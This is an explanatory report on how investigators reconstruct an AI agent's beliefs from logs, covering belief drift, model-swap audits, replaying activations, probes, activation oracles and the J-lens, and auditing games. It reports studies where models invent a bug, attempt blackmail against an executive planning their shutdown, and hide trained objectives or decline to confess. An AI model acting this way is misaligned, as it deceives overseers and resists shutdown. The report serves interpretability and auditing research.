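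$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.6}\approx0.69$$

If it moves to 0.95, the maintainer's word has had more influence than the agent's own estimates justify.

Deference is one explanation for the excess, but models may also handle evidence badly when no user has expressed an opinion. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested whether models' updates agree with their own probabilities. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, Chen's team used a model's stated probabilities for four hypotheses, and for the evidence under each one, to calculate what the model should conclude. They call the distance between that and its actual conclusion the information processing gap. The updates were nearly Bayesian when the evidence was presented in some ways, but in others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

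The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact calculation from the model's own numbers. Chen and colleagues infer that those numbers describe the world poorly. An investigator who wants to know what an agent believed after reading a test result should therefore be wary of calculating it from the agent's probability early in the log. It is safer to ask instances that have read the result.

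Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein-classification problems with every relevant probability in the prompt. The models updated badly without reasoning, but the newer ones came close to the exact answer when they reasoned. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten pieces of evidence in a guessing game where the models had to supply their own probabilities. The investigator can therefore isolate deference by keeping the reasoning setting the same and replacing the maintainer with an automated check that has the same record of approvals. If the agent moves to 0.69 for the check and 0.95 for the maintainer, deference is the more likely cause of the difference.

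*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within it, since it is unclear why a model's probabilities as a weather forecaster should match its probabilities in another role. An answer given in role-play therefore doesn't contradict the update agent's later warning.

A change that follows from new evidence is not a contradiction. Suppose an agent changes its answer after a test fails. If rerunning the model with the test result removed from the log restores the earlier answer, the agent probably did what its operators would want. Cases are harder when an answer changes and no message in between seems to justify it.

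### Beliefs that move as the context grows

The most detailed experiment on this is by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the same question again. They varied the activity in four ways:

- In debate, two models from different families took opposite sides and tried to convince each other.
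- In persuasion, one model worked on another for ten rounds with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.
- In reading, the model received political texts of up to 80,000 words, half of them conservative and half progressive.
- In research, the model searched for material itself and kept notes.

The conversations were about moral dilemmas and requests that one model accepted and the other refused. After reading or research, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Geng and colleagues measured stated belief mainly by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a task in which its choice of action or tool implied a position, and a second language model judged which position that was.

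The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
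| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |

GPT-5 changed most in conversation, and Grok 4's stated beliefs changed most after reading. Research usually changed stated beliefs less than reading did, perhaps because the research agents kept short summaries rather than whole texts. These models are from 2025, and their successors may be easier or harder to influence.

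The models' actions followed their stated beliefs only loosely. In conversation, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. Stated beliefs mostly shifted in the early rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An agent's log might therefore contain a new stated belief at turn five and actions that still fit the old one at turn ten. An investigator would most like to know whether the same questions changed on both measures, but the totals don't show this.

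The main analysis also has no control in which a model answers the same question twice, so some of each percentage may be due to chance. Chance seems especially likely to have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures for actions. A quarter of its actions changed after reading, but the net political movement was less than 9 percentage points, so many of the changes cancelled out. The results for stated beliefs after reading are more convincing, because the beliefs consistently moved towards the politics of the text, which chance alone would be unlikely to cause.

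Geng and colleagues then tried to find the passages responsible. They ranked the sentences in a text by similarity to the survey question and blanked out up to 200 of the closest, which had no consistent effect. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4's rate of change after conservative texts stayed between 83% and 90% however many sentences they removed. Similarity is a crude guide to what influences a model, as they acknowledge, but the result is a reason not to expect a single passage in a log to explain a change. If an investigator deletes a suspicious paragraph and sees no difference, the document it came from may still be responsible.

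A model's beliefs can drift even without outside text. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in the context. Those answers contain no new evidence, so a coherent believer's probabilities should not move on average, but the models' probabilities did move in the early repetitions. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, by Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, uses questions in which any option the model chooses is correct, so if the model changes its choice as the context grows, the reason cannot be that it has found the right answer.

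Over many sessions, it becomes harder to tell which changes in a model's beliefs are faults. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models on users whose views change. Models that adapted strongly to the user resisted drift poorly, while models that kept close to the facts missed changes they should have accepted. A record of stable beliefs may therefore come from a model that ignored a correction.

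Repeated summarising can also distort memory notes, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. For the update agent, "the reviewers skipped half the tests on Monday's release" might become "the reviewers sometimes skip tests" and then "reviews are unreliable". An instance that reads the last version will distrust a sound review, and its own transcript will not show why. The investigator should compare each saved version with the transcript it summarises, then give fresh instances the original sentence in place of the note. If they trust the review, the error came from the memory note.

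### A different model under the same name

The two answers may also come from different weights. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider might swap in a smaller or compressed model to save money, or send requests to another variant when the usual one is busy. The customer sees the same model name and has no access to the weights.

Auditors look for model swaps by comparing the service's replies with those of a reference copy they run themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests statistically whether the two are the same model. It uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider that recognised an audit could route it to the advertised model.

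Honest providers also differ because they run the same weights with different software and settings. To allow for this, *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts the reference model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to match the service. It then counts the replies that are still unusually improbable and compares that number with the number from legitimate set-ups. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services and, with a few hundred requests, detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model.

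These methods need a reference copy of the model, which outsiders have only for openly available models. They also test the model a provider serves today, while the contradictory answers may be a month old. The investigator could calculate how likely each candidate version was to produce the logged replies, but one transcript may contain too few replies to tell the versions apart. It is better for the operator to send a fixed set of questions every day and store the replies, so that a sudden change in their distribution shows when the model was switched.

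### Splitting the record first

Before trying to reconcile contradictory answers, the investigator should check that they come from comparable contexts. *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026), a formal scheme for beliefs held from different perspectives, attaches an observer and a situation to every recorded belief. Under this scheme, two beliefs conflict only if their contents contradict each other and their contexts are comparable. The investigator can apply the same idea to an agent's log by splitting it wherever a new conversation starts, the model version or role changes, relevant evidence arrives, or the software drops or summarises part of the model's context.

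How finely to split the logs depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know what the agent believed when it ran a command needs the logs from that instance just before the command. The investigator can pool the opening answers from many transcripts if the question is only about the beliefs that instances start with.

Splitting the log into periods leaves fewer answers to work from in each one. An investigator who starts a new period at every contradiction will find every period consistent and learn nothing, so each split needs a reason that doesn't depend on the contradictory answers, such as a timestamp, a version field or a logged message. If the order of the messages is lost, the investigator can't divide them into periods and has to use the logical methods for trying every order instead.

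### Reconciling what remains

Suppose the update agent gives three answers in one undivided stretch of a transcript: the release passed review, the reviewers ran every test, and the release is not safe. The system prompt includes the rule that a release is safe if it passed a review in which the reviewers ran every test. The rule is consistent with any two of these answers, but not with all three.

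One method is to look for maximal consistent subsets, which are sets of compatible answers that would become contradictory if any other answer were added. Here there are three, each omitting one answer. No answer appears in all three, so a cautious investigator draws no conclusion about any single answer. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) chooses the largest consistent subset, which is the same as deleting as few claims as possible. That works well when one stray claim conflicts with many others, but here the three subsets are tied at two answers each.

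Weights can break the tie. The investigator gives each answer a cost for changing it and each logical constraint a cost for breaking it, then chooses the assignment of true and false that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,[x_i\neq a_i]+\sum_j v_j\,[\text{constraint } j \text{ broken}]$$

Here $a_i$ is the logged answer, $x_i$ is the reconstructed belief, and each bracket is 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) uses a version in which some constraints are hard, meaning no solution may break them, and breaking any of the others adds a penalty.

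Suppose fresh instances repeat "it passed review" 90% of the time, "the reviewers ran every test" 60% of the time and "it is not safe" 80% of the time. The investigator gives these statements weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and gives the rule a weight of 2 because the system prompt states it outright.

| Reconstruction | Cost |
|---|---|
| The agent believed that the reviewers had not run every test. | 0.6 |
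| The agent believed that the release was safe. | 0.8 |
| The agent believed that the release had not passed review. | 0.9 |
| The agent believed all three answers and did not accept the rule. | 2.0 |

Changing more than one answer carries a penalty of at least 1.4, so the reconstruction with the lowest penalty is that the agent doubted the tests. If the rule had a weight of 0.5, the last row would have had the lowest penalty. The investigator should therefore set the weight by how confident they are that the agent accepted the rule, not by whether the rule is true.

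Simple percentages are a rough choice of weight. If each one were the chance that an answer matched the agent's belief, independently of the others, the correct weight would be $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, which gives 2.20, 0.41 and 1.39 for the three answers. The ranking is the same in this case, but it can change when a repair alters several answers. With percentages, changing two answers with 60% support has a total weight of 1.2, compared with 0.9 for changing one answer with 90% support. With the corrected weights, the totals are 0.81 and 2.20, so the order reverses. Under the same assumptions, if the agent certainly accepted the rule, the reconstruction with the lowest total weight of changed answers has a probability of only about 51%, and the next best has 19%.

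This way of reconciling answers goes back to *BeliefBank* (2021), which stored a model's true-or-false answers with its confidence in each and used a solver to reduce the total penalty for broken constraints. An earlier version also put relevant stored beliefs into the prompt and asked the question again. Researchers had to supply the constraints. ConCoRD, the system in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), removed much of that work. It generated several candidate answers to each question and used a second model to estimate which supported or contradicted each other. A MaxSAT solver then found the best combination.

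Newer systems differ mainly in which answers they revise or discard. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) first changes or weakens the latest answer and retracts older ones only if that fails. This is sensible for keeping a running system consistent, but in a reconstruction it would assume that the agent's earlier answer was the sincere one. Internal Coherence Maximization, the algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The model itself provides the support for each label, which suits an investigator better than support from outside experts.

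BeliefBank was designed to make a model's answers more accurate as well as more consistent. An investigator has to be careful with constraints drawn from facts about the world, because repairing contradictions with them tends to replace false beliefs with true ones, and a false belief may be why the agent went wrong.

The more basic objection is that the model may never have held the repaired set of beliefs that the solver produces. As Yamin and colleagues recognise, the agent's beliefs need not have been consistent. It may have called the release unsafe without ever connecting that to the tests.

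The best reply is to treat the repair as a hypothesis and test it on questions that weren't used to set the weights. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) similarly tests single facts by checking whether a model also answers neighbouring questions correctly. If the update agent doubted the tests, copies of it that start from the same point in the transcript should ask for the missing results when they can, and should call the release safe once they see a complete test report. If they read the report and still call the release unsafe, the repair has failed, and they probably don't accept the rule. If no consistent set of beliefs predicts their answers better than the contradictory set does, the investigator should leave the contradiction in the findings.

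## Replaying a log and reading the model's internal activations

Follow-up questions help little when a model may be hiding something, and they may never resolve a contradiction in its answers. If the weights still exist, an investigator can instead look for the belief in the model's internal state. This requires a replay, which recomputes the activations behind a logged text, and a reader, which is any tool that turns activations into something a person can interpret.

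### Recomputing the state

Suppose the update agent installed a faulty release, and its operator wants to know whether it thought the release was safe just before it ran the command. The replay has five steps:

1. Load the exact weights that the agent was running on, at the same numerical precision.
2. Rebuild the input as the model received it, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, memory notes, reasoning, and the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next.
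3. Run this text through the model, with the model's own logged words in place.
4. Save the activations at the moment of interest, here the last token before the installation command.
5. Apply a reader to them, and apply the same reader to comparison transcripts, such as ones in which the agent had conclusive test results.

The log supplies all the words in step 3, so the model doesn't generate any. In the usual kind of language model, the activations at one position depend only on that position and earlier ones. A single pass therefore gives the activations at every position in the transcript, and the failed installation can't affect those before the command. But if the software trimmed the context partway through the run, the investigator needs a separate pass for each version of the context.

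Regenerating the transcript is a different task, in which the model writes its replies again from the same starting point. It is much more fragile. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order may depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. Suppose the two likeliest next words are "install" with a probability of 0.4001 and "wait" with 0.3999. A rounding difference can reverse them, and everything the model writes afterwards then follows from a different word. In a replay, the same rounding difference might move a reader's score from 0.930 to 0.931. A failed regeneration therefore does not show that the replay is inaccurate. (Researchers sometimes want the variation, as when they resample a model's reasoning to see which parts mattered.)

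Rounding matters more in models that send each token through only some of their parts, because a tiny difference can change which parts process the token. The investigator can replay the log several times on different hardware and report how much the reader's score varies.

### What breaks a replay

Missing text distorts a replay more than rounding does. If the provider kept only a summary of the agent's reasoning, the original activations at the installation command may have depended on thousands of words that the replay lacks. If the system prompt is missing, the investigator can try several plausible ones, but should rely on a reading only if it is about the same under all of them.

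A replay can give the model different input from the original in ways that are easy to overlook. A log may store the text but not the tokens, and the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Some services also remove the reasoning from earlier turns before the model writes its next turn, so a replay that includes that reasoning gives the model text it didn't originally have.

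An investigator can partly check a replay by calculating the probability that the replayed model assigns to each word the agent wrote. If many of the words are extremely improbable at the original sampling settings, the replay probably has the wrong weights, format or context. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the replay is accurate, because a missing instruction may barely change the wording of most sentences. If the provider saved the original probabilities, the investigator can compare them directly with those from the replay.

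Replaying a log and reading the activations requires the weights of the model that produced it. For a closed model, only the provider can do this, and only if it has kept that version. Investigators of the 2026 Hugging Face attack could not query one model that had been deactivated.

### Linear probes

The simplest reader is a linear probe, a small classifier that gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. For activations $h$, it calculates

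$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probe separates examples with known labels.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a truth probe from 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They used activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, at the last token of each answer. They found that the probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

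To use such a probe on the update agent, the investigator would cut off the transcript before the command, add the sentence "this release is safe", and read the activations at the sentence's last token. They would then repeat this on a second copy of the transcript with "this release is not safe". Like the answer to a follow-up question, the result shows how the original instance would have treated the claim if it had come up, but it doesn't show that the instance was considering safety at the time.

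Deception probes are trained on honest and deceptive responses instead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deceptive responses are hard to find. Researchers often ask a model to play a dishonest character, or fine-tune it to give wrong answers after a trigger. A probe trained on such examples may detect role-play or a trained reaction to the trigger, and miss a model that is trying to mislead someone. If the labels come from reasoning in which models openly plan to deceive, the probe may detect only talk of deception.

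A probe for deception also works only if deceptive responses have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack even though no component of the program is dedicated to it. Each instance may come from a separate search through possible moves. Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in a model's behaviour with no shared internal cause for a probe to find.

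### When a reading counts as a belief

Even a very accurate probe may be detecting something other than belief, such as whether a sentence resembles an encyclopedia entry. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation represents a belief. The last column of the table below applies them to the truth probes of Slocum and colleagues.

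| Criterion | What it requires | How the truth probes do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation marks true statements as true on matters the model can be expected to know. | Well, on simple facts. |
| Coherence | Its values for related claims fit together, so that a claim and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1. | Partly. When training replaced one fact with another, the probe's verdicts on both usually flipped. This does not show that the probabilities add up. |
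| Uniformity | The same representation works across different subjects. | Fairly well. The probe carried over to new collections of statements. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it answers and acts. | Unknown. A correct classification can't show this. |

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. A probe that works on the statements it was tested on may fail on others, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect many internal structures to be approximately coherent. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree. Uniformity matters a great deal for reading logs, because a probe trained on geography doesn't help with software releases unless both subjects share a representation.

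To test whether the model uses a representation, the investigator has to change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose that pushing the update agent's activations towards "true" for "this release is safe" makes its copies install the release more often, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction does not. Then the agent probably relies on what the probe reads. The push should also affect other decisions that depend on the release's safety, because if it changes only installations, it could be acting on the installation command directly.

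### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe is limited to the question its labels define. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. The training examples included question-and-answer conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text around the position a set of activations came from. Oracles with narrow training already did well on unfamiliar tasks, and each added type of training improved the results.

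One test used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it had to help a user guess "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the goal and the secret word from the model's activations. An investigator could similarly give an oracle the activations from just before the update agent's command and ask whether the agent expected the installation to fail.

The oracle may reconstruct the surrounding words from the activations and infer a plausible answer from those words, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the text-inversion confound. This is a serious weakness in a replay because the investigator already has the words. If the agent had just read "two tests failed" and the oracle answers that the agent doubted the release, the answer may be no better than what any other model could infer from the transcript.

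The investigator can therefore ask an ordinary language model the same questions about the text alone, and focus on the answers where it and the oracle differ. The oracle may simply have made a mistake, so the investigator still needs to check those answers. A better way to test the oracle is to train one of two versions of a model to hold some belief, then give both versions the same text. An oracle that only reconstructs the text can't tell the two versions apart.

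*Building Better Activation Oracles* also proposes better conversations for training, input from several layers and positions at once, text written by the studied model, and stronger injection of the activations. According to the paper, these changes would probably solve the problems only in part, and the largest gains would probably come from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

### The J-space

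Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a reader that needs no labelled examples. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures which words an activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one position affects the last layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

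$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations at one moment and then scoring words with the model's normal procedure gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate a concept the model is ready to talk about from one that happens to affect its next word in a particular text. The J-space is the set of states that can be built from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

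A Tylenol example shows why this could help reconstruct a model's beliefs. A user mentions taking either 1,000 mg, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and says the pain has gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, the lens's top words included "safe" for the smaller dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the larger, although the text contained no such judgements. In an earlier version of the same model, before it was trained to be an assistant, the lens gave words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses. An investigator who replays a log through the wrong version can therefore miss a judgement that the deployed model made.

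Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the lens before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered that it had thought of rugby. In a larger test, they split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the representation's variance.

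They also applied the lens to transcripts from safety tests of Anthropic's models, which comes close to replaying an incident log. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic and wrote a reply that ignored them. The lens output included "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so the model had apparently recognised them as a trick. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared in the lens output at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

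In a third test, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the scenario. Removing the directions for such words reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's belief that the situation was artificial was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still refrained from blackmail in most runs without that belief.

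The lens is harder to interpret when nobody has intervened, because it outputs words and a belief is an attitude towards a claim. If "unsafe" appears as the update agent reaches the installation command, the agent may believe the release is unsafe, may have just ruled that out, or may be repeating a word it has read. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it, and that telling a model to ignore a concept also made it appear. The J-lens does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, but its list of words has no probabilities that an investigator could test for accuracy or coherence.

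A word's absence from the lens is also weak evidence. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one when asked to continue the passage, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about the part of speech. An investigator whose log is missing the original question could therefore get a different reading from the same passage. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at a time. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

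A model may use much of what it knows without going through the J-space. Anthropic reports that the model does not need the J-space to recall simple facts or write fluently. If the update agent took for granted that a vendor's releases were safe, that belief could have guided the installation without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space.

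### How to check a reader

A method for reading a model's beliefs from its activations has to be tested on cases where the belief is already known. Smith and colleagues' central objection is that researchers don't have enough such cases for deception. When an honest model answers several versions of a question consistently, its answers are often good evidence of what it believes. But investigators want a deception detector when the model may be lying, so they can't rely on its answers to label the test cases.

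The usual solution is to ask the model what it believes in a neutral setting and assume that it keeps that belief under pressure, as Ren and colleagues did in the MASK benchmark. Smith and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. When a system prompt identified Google's Gemini as Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

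With the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once told to stop role-playing. In one of these prompts it was guarding a secret facility, and its answer included stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing a story. A researcher who labelled both cases as lies would be training a detector on a sincere mistake and a piece of fiction, and a probe that disagreed with those labels might be right.

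### Implanted facts

One possible way around this is to train a belief into a model, so that researchers know what they put there. Slocum and colleagues did this with false claims of varying plausibility, from a golfer refusing to join a rival tour to gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: arguing for the claim in a system prompt, altering the parts of the model linked to it (mechanistic editing), and fine-tuning the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true (synthetic document fine-tuning). In the fine-tuning, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim everywhere.

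They then looked for three signs of belief: the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents its genuine knowledge. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

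Prompting and training on documents both made models use most of the facts in related tasks. When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the facts, while models trained on documents usually kept all but the least plausible ones. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to strengthen prompted beliefs by fine-tuning a model on documents together with a prompt that lists the relevant facts. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the fine-tuned model still abandoned the beliefs after repeated objections, and they were weaker than those from ordinary document training.

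The standard truth probe classified most prompted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, even though the models readily abandoned the prompted facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the models did not genuinely believe the prompted facts. This is less of a problem for someone reading a log, who usually wants to know what the agent treated as true when it acted. The probe may identify that correctly, but it does not show how easily the agent would have changed its mind.

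In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any single direction in the model's activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted with documents, it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

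The model may believe a fact even when the probe picks it out. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was. True implanted facts helped control for this, because a probe that only detected invented documents would have misclassified those facts too.

Implanted facts only partly answer the objection. Researchers know which belief they tried to implant, and they have a matching model without it. But they still have to find out whether the implant worked, and Smith and colleagues point out that this takes the same kinds of test they would use on any other model. The answer can also vary by context. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text. If researchers train a model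 to hide an implanted belief, they lose the easiest way to confirm that it is still there.

### Beliefs implanted through reactions

Smith and colleagues suggest concentrating on beliefs that affect a model's behaviour beyond what it says about them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction was written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. There were about 340 reactions for each belief, and they almost never named it.

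The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice, so the model did not have to write anything. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why an event had happened, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief in 31 to 41% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift, and a general turn towards positive or negative replies explained only part of it.

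Wu and colleagues also predicted some effects on unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable, on factual questions that both answered correctly when that option was absent. So if an agent's log contains "I don't know", the agent may have been able to answer but had a low opinion of its own competence.

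The belief was partly detectable in the models' activations. In three models, the researchers used 12 questions of the trained kind to find the direction in which training had moved the activations. Adding that direction to the original, untrained model shifted its answers to other kinds of question towards the same belief. The shift was at most 30 to 60% as large as the one training had produced. This is evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. An investigator could also look for this direction in a replay, provided the original model is available for comparison.

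It is less clear whether the direction represents a belief in the full sense. A person who feels incapable should show it most when a task is difficult, but the models' preference for the trained replies depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral introduction, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They also did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence.

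### Auditing models with something to hide

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and other groups try to discover it. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Their model believed that the automated judges used in its training had certain biases, such as liking chocolate in recipes. It had learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the aim. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed.

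Gurnee and colleagues later tried the J-lens on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" ranked near the top at the start of its replies, even when the question was what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared when they used the J-lens on a version without the hidden aim, or when they used an older method, the logit lens, on the misaligned model. The comparison between the two versions is convincing because they were given identical questions and differed only in their training. But unlike the teams in the original game, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for.

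Such words need careful interpretation. A second model was trained on documents about cheating on programming tasks, and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed many words like "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common after the training on documents, before reinforcement learning began, so they may have reflected what the model had learned about itself or the subject as much as an intention to cheat on that request.

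*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods more systematically. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. All 56 still showed their behaviour more than the original model did.

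The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each figure below is the average across all 56 models, with 16 runs per model.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
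| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the activations helped with only some models. For models trained on the documents and given the weaker training against confession, tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations instead, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points for models given the stronger training against confession. Activation Oracles were among the best of these tools. In one case they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 14 out of 16, though two methods that didn't need activations reached 15.

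The results may overstate how well these methods read activations, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a harmful behaviour that emerges during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model and harder to find.

In another respect, the benchmark is harder than most incident investigations. The auditor had to guess what was wrong without any clue where to start, and it often failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. The update agent's operator already has a specific question, whether the agent thought the release was safe, and only has to judge whether the activations support one answer.

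The poor result for honesty steering is a reason not to use a reader to extract a confession. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on those false admissions. If an investigator steers the update agent's activations towards honesty and it then says it knew the release was faulty, the steering may have caused the admission. The investigator should apply the same steering to copies that had every reason to think the release was safe, and see whether they confess too.

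## Written reasoning as evidence of belief

An investigator without the weights cannot read a model's activations, but the log may contain its chain of thought. In many logs this is the most direct evidence of belief. The model wrote it before acting, without an investigator questioning it, and it often includes doubts and reasons that the final answer leaves out. Suppose the update agent writes, "The reviewers skipped two tests, but there is a backup, so I'll install it", then runs the installation command. The command alone would fit many combinations of belief and aim, but the written reasoning also shows two of the agent's beliefs and how it weighed them.

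The written reasoning is also part of the model's computation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that, on complex problems, a model may have to write down its goals and conclusions because it cannot do the whole computation in a single pass.

On easier problems, the model may have nearly settled its answer before it starts writing. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models from many points in their reasoning about maths problems. When the smallest model ran in thinking mode, 61% of its responses were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onwards. The conclusion of a long chain of thought may therefore be a belief that the model held at the beginning.

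### Withheld and summarised reasoning

Many logs lack the full text of the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits.

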